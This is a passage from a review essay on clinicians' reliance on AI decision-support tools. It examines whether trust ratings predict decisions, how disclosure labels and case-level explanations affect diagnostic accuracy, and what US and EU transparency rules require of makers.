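The benchmark is harder to estimate when patient records are detailed, because every case is different and researchers can't observe how often the tool is right for patients exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming that an ideal decision-maker could know the outcome of each case, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the better choice for each group. If the limits are far apart, the size of the discrimination loss is uncertain.

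The framework also covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit cases where a sonographer moves partway towards the tool's estimate. A discrimination loss can arise because clinicians misjudge the tool or because they misjudge themselves, so explaining the tool's output may do little for a doctor whose problem is overconfidence.

### When more acceptance is a benefit

Clinicians who ignore a good tool can benefit from accepting more of its advice even if they get no better at judging it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment in which dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong.

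The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched in 14% of cases when it was wrong and 10% when it was right, so the 86% is no sign that they knew when to switch. Their final answers were right in 626 of these 1,953 cases (32%), whereas following the AI every time would have made them right in 71%. An interface that raised both switching rates to 50% would have made them right in about half of the cases, even without helping them tell when the AI was right.

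Berger and colleagues found a milder version of this across ten datasets, which ranged from skin cancer and colonoscopy to fake hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and strongly reluctant to switch. Out of every 100 cases, there were about 34 disagreements. People's final answers were right in about 18 of these, but would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI.

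Whether people need to accept more of a tool's advice or get better at judging it depends on how accurate they and the tool are. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so Berger and colleagues conclude that simply accepting more of its advice would have helped a great deal. For book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, accepting more advice would have helped little, and people needed to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

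Taken to its limit, this argument leaves no role for the clinician's judgment. In the 100-case example, always following the tool would give the right answer 80% of the time, slightly more often than the clinician using interface B. With a d′ of 0.52, the best criterion is to accept nearly everything, and the clinician's judgment adds almost nothing to the tool's. With B's d′ of 1.37, the best criterion accepts about 93% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice, for an accuracy of about 82%. Better discrimination therefore allows the clinician and the tool to be more accurate together than the tool is alone.

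Learning when to doubt the tool also offers some protection if the tool gets worse, for example after a software update or when a hospital buys a new scanner. Clinicians who have only learned to accept more advice will accept more of the new errors too. A maker with results like those for interface A could fairly claim that clinicians made better use of a good tool, if the tool is right in most disagreements with clinicians at the hospital in question and its errors aren't too dangerous. But the maker shouldn't claim that clinicians had learned when to doubt the tool.

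## Do clinicians' stated views predict what they do?

Several teams have asked clinicians whether an explanation helped them and also recorded the same clinicians' decisions, and the match between the two is usually weak. Makers therefore usually can't rely on a short questionnaire to test a new feature, even though it takes much less work than recording hundreds of decisions and checking which were right.

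### Early studies

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the clearest early tests, although its participants were members of the public. In the main experiment, 102 people looked at photos of 24 meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. Most received answers from a simulated AI, and 65 also saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

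When asked to choose between two kinds of explanation, 65% of people said they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both. Choosing the explanation people preferred would therefore have led to more errors.

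The ratings were still useful for judging whether to add explanations. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answers (3.56 vs. 3.17 out of 5), and they were also more accurate (74% vs. 68%). But the ratings were misleading about which kind to add, since people gave higher ratings to the less helpful kind.

Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Clinicians who study a tool's explanations at a demonstration may likewise form different opinions than they would while treating patients.

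Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found a gap between how doctors rated advice and what they decided. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, yet the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Their ratings alone would have suggested that they resisted AI advice more than they did.

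The radiologists were also better than the other physicians at rating the advice, marking wrong advice down about two and a half times as much. But wrong advice seemed to affect both groups' diagnoses to a similar degree, since radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice and the others did 38% better.

Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed every case that came with wrong advice. They call these doctors susceptible, which may be too harsh. Each doctor saw only two such cases, and nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes on their own.

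In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis, a task with no agreed right answer. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation showing which patient data had mattered most. The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by about the same amount with the explanation (85 ml an hour) as without it (90 ml an hour).

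Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings didn't prescribe closer to the AI's doses than those who gave lower ones. The general attitudes towards AI that doctors reported before the experiment accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how close their doses were to the AI's.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to assess explanations given to clinical experts. The result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because a useful explanation might persuade a doctor to reject the AI's recommended dose. A doctor who would have followed the AI anyway would also end up close to its dose, whatever they thought of the explanation.

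In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) could check clinicians' decisions against known diagnoses. They had 116 clinicians distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for and outlined them on the image.

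Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, the explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%. Their accuracy had risen from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses alone, and it reached 73.2% with explanations, a further gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Their agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9% with explanations, which could also be due to chance.

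The trust ratings in this study may partly reflect whether the AI confirmed what clinicians already thought. They averaged 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the AI and 4.80 when the clinician didn't. But in the final phase, which also displayed the AI's certainty, clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses about as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95).

Explanations of this kind may help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, found that such explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a standard AI. The 2024 ratings gave no basis for inferring this benefit, because they rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

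### The gestational-age study

Nicolson and colleagues' study of fetal age provides the best evidence that clinicians can tell when explanations help them. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads in each of three stages. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both estimates and explanations. Each "this looks like that" explanation used heat maps and parts of earlier images that the model had treated as similar. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none had trained to estimate age by eye.

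| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimates (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

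The predictions cut the average error by a third. The error fell further with explanations, but not significantly (p = 0.6), and the changes in trust and reliance were not significant either. Confidence rose significantly with explanations, but only by 0.06 points, and some clinicians may have felt surer because it was their third attempt.

Clinicians also became less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice. Their comfort rating fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 afterwards, even though their average error had decreased by nine days. A hospital that asked only about comfort might have dropped a tool that made its staff much more accurate.

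Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, errors fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more. The correlation between helpfulness rating and change in error was −0.74 (a negative change in error is an improvement).

Two of the clinicians illustrate the pattern. One wrote that the explanations had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The other wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

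With only ten people, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.21 and −0.93. Some clinicians also didn't fit the pattern. One said the explanations hadn't really influenced them but improved by 2.8 days, while the one whose error rose most called the explanations interesting. Nicolson and colleagues also tested many other characteristics, which made a strong correlation more likely to appear by chance.

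Clinicians gave the rating after they had finished with the explanations, so a hospital can't use it to decide in advance which clinicians should see them. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

It is also unclear what clinicians gained from explanations they found helpful. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most people who moved closer to its estimates would have become more accurate. The helpfulness rating may therefore reflect how far the explanations persuaded clinicians to follow the model, which would have done harm if the model had been worse.

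Nagendran's null result conflicts with this less than it seems to, because Nicolson and colleagues compared ratings with the change in each clinician's error once explanations were added, which tests more directly whether the explanations helped. But Nagendran's sample was almost nine times as large. Its result also counts against the idea that clinicians call an explanation helpful when it persuades them, since the intensive-care doctors who valued the explanations didn't prescribe closer to the AI's doses. The gestational-age result justifies repeating the study with more clinicians, but it is weak support for replacing measurements of accuracy with helpfulness ratings.

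### How closely do trust and reliance go together?

Larger studies have found a weak link between how much people say they trust a tool and how much they rely on it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, recruited 300 members of the public and analysed data from 298. Participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right in 11 cases. They filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

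Trust correlated at 0.25 with how often people's final decisions matched the AI's advice. Among the 146 people who made a first decision before seeing the advice, trust correlated equally with how often they changed their decision when the AI disagreed. The two behavioural measures correlated much more strongly with each other (0.70).

Spillner and colleagues also found that reliance could change without a matching change in trust. People who made a first decision alone later accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the advice immediately, but deciding first had no overall effect on reported trust. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust than others but relied on the AI about as much.

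The link was about as weak in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists classified 24 images of skin lesions with AI advice that was wrong in five cases. As in Peters and Scharlau's experiment, those who trusted the AI more switched to its right answers more often but also gave up more of their own right answers when it was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variance in these two measures. Its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, which correspond to correlations of 0.24 and −0.21, so the published figures appear to be the correlations written as percentages.

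A correlation of 0.25 is of little use for predicting what one person will do. Suppose trust ratings and reliance on the AI both followed bell curves. Someone using the ratings to guess whether a participant relied on the AI more than the median participant would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even perfect guesses would show only how readily clinicians accept advice, regardless of whether the advice is correct.

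In a pilot reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right.

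The three ratings averaged 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Even so, participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections. Without them, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

Choudhury and colleagues warn that people who trust wrong advice less won't necessarily reject it. This is true, but the nurses' trust ratings and decisions may have been fairly consistent. In the paper's statistical model, a nurse with typical attitudes and a fairly easy case would rate a right recommendation at about 4.8 and a wrong one at about 4.0, the middle of the scale. Accepting half of the wrong recommendations would be consistent with that middling level of trust.

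The researchers didn't test whether participants were more likely to reject the recommendations they had rated low, although their data would allow it. If participants usually rejected advice they had rated low, the main problem would be that wrong advice looked too convincing. If they often accepted it, they would need help acting on their doubts.

### What a wish for transparency can support

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of acute-care clinicians at one hospital group. Most said that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, and all rated transparency as important or very important. These answers are good evidence that acute-care clinicians there want explanations and might resist a tool without them, which may justify the cost of building and testing explanations. But the survey didn't record any clinical decisions, so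 it isn't evidence that explanations would improve those decisions.

Clinicians' answers to a general question can be an unreliable guide even to what they want. The same researchers showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation, which fits the survey. But eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, although disclosing that a recommendation comes from an AI is one of the most basic forms of transparency. One intensive-care physician said people were tired of the term. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so some clinicians may have been responding to other differences.

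Stated preferences can also suggest where to test explanations. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that explanations mattered more for complex decisions, and some thought that junior staff needed them most. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, however, the accuracy that clinicians gained from explanations rose slightly with their experience of examining skin lesions under magnification (a correlation of 0.2).

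### Why views and decisions differ

Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in a tool as a whole, but clinicians decide whether to follow its advice one patient at a time. A radiologist who is sceptical of AI may still accept its advice about an obvious tumour, and an enthusiast may overrule it when the patient's history suggests a different diagnosis. General attitudes to technology are even less specific to the decision. Among the dermatologists, neither enthusiasm for technology nor a feeling of control over it predicted trust in the AI or reliance on it.

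People also have limited insight into what influenced them. Buçinca and colleagues cite one experiment in which more confident participants performed worse, and another in which participants couldn't accurately estimate their own performance. The effect of an explanation is particularly hard to judge. A doctor who sees a suggested dose and the reasons for it together never finds out what they would have done with the dose alone. Nicolson's clinicians had already made estimates for the same images without explanations, which may be one reason their ratings were more informative.

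Some people give the answer they think will make a good impression. Gaube and colleagues mention this as a possible reason the radiologists rated AI advice low, since experts may not want to seem impressed by a machine. The same motive can also make answers more favourable to a tool. The mock alerts in the acute-care interviews came from a clinical trial that involved several of the researchers, and clinicians may have been reluctant to criticise a colleague's project.

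Measurement error can make a real link look weaker than it is. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behavioural measure)

The dermatologists' trust scale was very reliable, meaning consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.9 out of 1. But on average, each dermatologist had only two or three cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong, so the measure of how often they kept their own right answer must have been very noisy. If its reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two measures would appear as 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.26. Trust ratings may therefore predict a clinician's behaviour over hundreds of cases better than these short experiments suggest.

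Random error tends to average out across a group, however, so it probably doesn't explain why Buçinca's participants preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took too much effort to check. People may have accepted the AI's answers to avoid that effort, and may have thought the AI more competent because its explanations were demanding.

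Workload could have a similar effect in a hospital. A doctor can sincerely value explanations and still not read them on a busy night shift. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that a long series of difficult prescriptions may have led doctors to settle early on a rule of thumb about whether to use the explanations. In the gestational-age study, clinicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on each image with explanations and 17.2 seconds without them, a difference that was not significant. Each explanation contained several image comparisons, so some clinicians probably did not study them closely.

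### When ratings carry information

Ratings are most informative when they concern a single output. Gaube's physicians and Choudhury's participants both rated wrong advice lower before anyone told them it was wrong. Gaube's physicians were also less confident in diagnoses that were wrong. A hospital could use such doubts, for example by offering a second opinion whenever a clinician follows the tool's advice but reports low confidence in the result.

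Ratings of an explanation are also more credible when the clinicians giving them have handled the same cases with and without it. Even then, ratings are a poor way to judge which of two designs is safer, because clinicians can like an explanation for reasons unrelated to catching errors.

Written comments can reveal specific faults that an average score would hide. One clinician in Nicolson's study complained that the heat maps and boxes often bore no relation to the image, and some doctors in Nagendran's thought the patient data listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. Developers investigating such complaints should first check whether the explanation accurately reflects what the model did. If it does, the doctors may have found a fault in the model, and rewriting the explanation until they approve of it would hide that fault.

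## Does information about a model's training and testing change decisions for the right reasons?

The explanations in those experiments each concerned one patient's case, but model-level disclosure describes the whole tool, so clinicians have to work out what it means for each patient. For example, the chest X-ray tool's data sheet includes a warning that the tool performs badly on children. A doctor who reads the warning should give the tool's output less weight for a six-year-old and about the same weight as before for an adult. If the doctor instead trusts the tool more for both patients because a frank data sheet makes a good impression, the disclosure has changed decisions for the wrong reason.

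### What makers have to disclose

One well-known format is the model facts label, a one-page summary that Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed in 2020. It works like the label on a medicine. Their example, for a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, listed what the model predicts and for whom, where its training data came from and how accurate the model was in testing. It also gave directions for use and a warning that the model might be inaccurate outside its target population, which was mainly adults who weren't in intensive care.

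US rules for health-record software currently require similar information. Since January 2025, developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and funded the tool, its known risks, training data and performance, and the plan for monitoring it. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the aim was to let users determine for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and effective.

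That duty ends on December 28, 2026, when a deregulatory rule from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, takes effect (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and said the AI disclosures had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removes the AI disclosures. Nonalgorithmic reports that one of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened them during care.

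The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support tools as medical devices. Federal law exempts software if, among other conditions, its maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that makers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data went into it and how it performed in testing.

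The EU AI Act will require more. Article 13 obliges makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its training data and its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can properly understand its capabilities and limits. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act's original timetable they start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

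None of these rules requires makers to show that clinicians understand the information. Separate FDA guidance on human factors comes closest, recommending that makers of some devices watch people use the devices and question them about information critical to safety.

### The myeloma study

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested what doctors do with information about a model's training and testing. In 12 scenarios, 32 physicians chose between two treatments, "red" and "blue", for a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. His fitness, genetic risk and other illnesses varied between scenarios.

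The physicians chose a treatment at least three times in each scenario. They first saw results from a clinical trial and learned whether it would have accepted this patient. In the trial, red gave better survival than the other treatment, and side effects were similar. Then they saw a machine-learning model's predictions for the patient. Finally, they learned whether the model's training data included similar patients and how well the model had performed in outside tests. Hussain and colleagues invented both the trial results and the predictions so nobody could recognise them.

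In four scenarios, neither source of evidence applied to the patient. He was too frail for the trial, and the model's training data included nobody with chronic kidney disease, which he had. In three of these scenarios, the model's predictions also differed from the trial's results.

| Scenario | Model's predictions | Switched after the predictions | Switched after the notice about training data |
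|---|---|---|---|
| J | Better survival with red, worse side effects with blue | 7 of 32 | Shift towards red reversed |
| K | No survival benefit from red, similar side effects | 23 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| L | No survival benefit from red, worse side effects with blue | 10 of 32 | 9 of 32 |

In K, 23 physicians switched to blue after seeing the predictions, and only three changed their choice again after learning about the training data. Their average confidence fell, but the evidence for this is fairly weak because the overall test for a change in confidence across the three stages was not significant (p = 0.087).

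Hussain and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that clinicians may over-rely on models. K doesn't show whether they do, because nobody can say which treatment was right. Going back to red would have meant relying on a trial that excluded patients like this one. The unfavorable information about the training data also came with favorable test results, which is why one of the six physicians interviewed about K considered the notice "a disclaimer and not a big deal."

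Scenarios C and D are stronger evidence of over-reliance. In both, the trial did apply to the patient and supported red, yet 21 physicians in C and 28 in D switched to blue before they knew anything about the model's training or testing.

The notice about training data had more effect in J and L. In J, both the shift towards red and a rise in confidence reversed. In L, nine physicians switched after the notice, and the reported result (p = 0.008) implies that all nine moved in the same direction, so they weren't just wavering. But this result misses the stricter threshold that Hussain and colleagues set to allow for the many tests they ran.

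Physicians in the study generally put survival first, which may be why they kept their new choice in K, where the predictions differed from the trial only on survival. In J and L they also had to weigh a difference in side effects, and doubts about the model may have been enough to change a close decision. The disclosure would seem to barely matter in a study that used only K, but to matter a good deal in one that used only L.

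Comparing K with scenario G helps isolate the effect of the notice. The model made the same kind of predictions in both, and the trial excluded both patients, but in G the training data included similar patients. Confidence and ratings of the model's reliability rose after the notice in G and fell in K, so the physicians were responding to its content. If the notice had also guided their treatment choices, more of them should have abandoned blue in K than in G. Only three switched in K, so any such difference was at most three physicians out of 32.

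Three scenarios had a fourth stage, in which physicians learned whether the model had passed a replication test. It checked whether the model could reproduce the trial's results in data on similar patients from outside the trial. Confidence and reliability ratings rose after a pass and fell after a failure, but the changes were significant in only one scenario. When Hussain and colleagues asked the physicians to describe the test in their own words, 20 of the 32 were unsure or got it wrong.

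The gap between how physicians reacted and what they understood is smaller than it sounds. The question covered only the replication test, so the answers don't show that physicians had forgotten or misunderstood the much simpler notice about training data. Doctors can also make sensible use of a pass or a fail without knowing the method behind it. But a doctor who doesn't know what a test covers can't tell when a pass has little to do with the patient. In the scenario with the significant changes, the trial would have excluded the patient, so a pass was only indirect evidence about him.

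One physician drew the wrong lesson from the notice about missing patients, saying in an interview, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." Average confidence fell, but if many clinicians reacted as this physician did, a survey would show higher trust in a tool just after its maker had given them a reason to doubt it.

In the interviews, unlike in the main results, participants tended to favour the treatment that the trial supported after they saw the notice. Hussain and colleagues suspect that an observer's presence influenced them, so a disclosure may look more effective in a supervised test than it would on a ward. The participants were also not typical of hospital doctors, since 29 of the 32 were still in training and only 11% of the physicians invited took part.

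### Which kind of information helps?

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for physicians from an experiment with 272 participants, originally reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but telling them how accurate it had been on similar past cases did. The participants were US adults from an online panel, not clinicians, and they judged whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

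| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Showing the AI's accuracy for similar people therefore helped about as much as showing a plain confidence score. It added 2.5 percentage points compared with showing the AI's answer alone, which could well be due to chance.

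The overall accuracy figure raised people's odds of following the AI's advice by 32% when the advice was right and by 33% when it was wrong. The second increase wasn't statistically significant by itself, partly because each person saw only eight wrong answers. But the similar increases suggest that the figure made people more compliant rather than better at judging the advice.

Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong answers so that four came with low figures for confidence and similar-case accuracy, and four came with misleadingly high ones. People who saw either figure were less likely to accept the errors with low figures than people who saw only the AI's answer, but more likely to accept the errors with high figures. The original results don't support Gurney and colleagues' description of the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". On those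 errors, people who saw this figure did slightly, but not significantly, better than people who saw a confidence score, and worse than people who saw neither. A hospital would need to know how many of a tool's errors come with a low figure before it could expect any benefit.

The groups also didn't differ in how well they said they understood the AI. Gurney and colleagues suggest that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. But all the groups judged the same cases and received feedback after every decision, so exposure can't explain why some did better than others. Behzad and colleagues didn't test understanding, so the groups may have differed in ways that self-ratings didn't capture.

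In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) also studied non-clinicians, showing 418 members of the UK public 15 outputs from an AI that looks for melanoma in images of skin lesions. One group learned at the start that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the AI's output. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each output and how likely it was to be accurate.

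Ventura and colleagues report in their abstract that only this disclosure of limits reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. A 30-item trust questionnaire at the end showed no clear effect. They compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. "Reliably" somewhat overstates the result because the group that learned about the limits differed significantly in calibration from the group with the least information on only three of these measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy.

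The group that learned about the limits also trusted the outputs more, at about 73 out of 100 compared with 67. This may have been an improvement if 67 was too low. But this group had also seen two example outputs, and it didn't differ significantly from a group that saw examples without the warning about image changes, so the examples may account for the effect. The analysis averaged each person's ratings over the 15 cases, so it can't show whether people doubted the outputs they should have.

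Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, and the introductory information for about 3%. But they mostly measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance on that same set, so calibration would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

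### Testing each step from label to decision

Makers who say a label improves clinicians' trust can check each step between the label and the decision. Software logs record who opened the label, when and for how long. The logs should cover training sessions as well as clinical shifts, because a doctor who studied the label during training may not need to open it later at the bedside.

Researchers should next test what clinicians remember from the label, some days later and without letting them see it. The questions should cover facts that could change a decision, such as which patients the tool performs badly on, before any technical details of its validation. Clinicians should answer in their own words before seeing a list of options, which can remind them of the answer.

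Clinicians then have to apply what they remember to a new patient. Researchers can test this by presenting short cases, including some patients the tool doesn't suit, and asking how likely the tool's output is to be right, without mentioning the label. Physicians in the myeloma study skipped this step because the researchers told them whether the training data included patients like theirs. Hussain and colleagues point out that doctors in practice would have to judge this themselves.

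Finally, researchers need to check whether an unfavourable disclosure changes decisions about the right patients. Suppose they test two labels for the X-ray tool, both with the warning about children. The table gives the share of cases in which doctors follow the tool.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 78% |
| Label A | 81% | 52% |
| Label B | 88% | 86% |

With label A, doctors follow the tool much less often for children and about as often as before for adults. With label B, they follow it more often for everyone, including the patients the warning is about. If there are as many children as adults, overall reliance falls from 79% to 66.5% with A and rises to 87% with B, so a maker who looked only at overall reliance could pick the wrong label.

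Even label A might do harm. If the tool is right for 65% of children and doctors working alone are right for 75%, doctors should generally rely on it less. But a doctor who would be right for only 50% without it may still do better by following it. Researchers therefore need cases with known answers, which the myeloma study didn't have.

They should also check that clinicians are responding to the content of the warning. One way is to give other clinicians the same label with a warning about different patients, such as pregnant women. If these clinicians become as wary of the tool's outputs for children as those who were warned about children, they are reacting to the presence of a warning rather than its content.

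Counting the clinicians who complete each step shows where a label fails. Of 100 clinicians, perhaps 60 open the label, 40 of those 60 remember the warning, 25 of those 40 apply it to a new patient, and 20 of those 25 change their decision. Clearer wording might help some of the 20 who opened the label and forgot the warning, but not the 40 who never opened it. If the warning is about children, an alert that appears whenever the patient is a child would reach all 100 without relying on their memory. Hussain and colleagues suggest such alerts for patients unlike those in the training data, as well as making clinicians review information about the model's quality before they see its predictions.

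### Labels for people who don't treat patients

Clinicians aren't the only readers of labels. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on ONC's proposal opposed removing the disclosures, and that some argued the real readers are the hospital staff who buy AI tools, govern their use and monitor their safety. Before a purchase, these staff can use a label to check whether the developer tested the tool on patients like theirs. Afterwards, they can compare the tool's actual performance with the promised performance, as can auditors and regulators.

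Clinicians may depend on this work. Mingels and Penders found that their interviewees largely left trust and accountability to institutions. The clinicians they interviewed reported limited support for dealing with uncertainty or errors in AI tools.

This is a good defence of labels. ONC found that clinicians rarely open them during care, but that is little evidence of how purchasers use them. A committee that reads the warning and keeps the X-ray tool out of the children's hospital protects patients even if no doctor there has heard of the label. Its decision may also improve trust calibration without changing anyone's trust, because a tool used only on suitable patients will be right more often.

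But the defence doesn't support the claim that labels help clinicians judge a tool's advice better. Makers who rely on it should test labels on purchasers, because hospital committees can misread them too. They could give committees descriptions of suitable and unsuitable tools, with and without labels, and count how many unsuitable ones the committees reject. From December 28, US hospitals may have to ask developers for the information, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every model update.

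## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

A case-level explanation is easier to test than a label because it concerns a single answer that is either right or wrong. Researchers can show clinicians both right and wrong answers from the tool, with and without explanations, and see whether the explanations help them tell which answers are right.

A gain in average accuracy doesn't show that explanations helped clinicians catch more of the tool's errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations added 2.8 percentage points, but the dermatologists always saw them second, on images they had already diagnosed with the AI's predictions alone. A second look may account for some of the gain. Also, 20 of the 76 dermatologists were less accurate with explanations.

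### Early experiments

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. For some patients, the clinicians saw a machine-learning model's recommendation with one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations didn't significantly increase clinicians' agreement with a panel of expert psychopharmacologists. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily read explanation, clinicians made significantly worse choices than they did without a recommendation.

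In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built models that made systematic errors. One diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and some also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had responded to. If the heat map highlighted an irrelevant part, the clinician had a good reason to ignore the model's diagnosis.

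| | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

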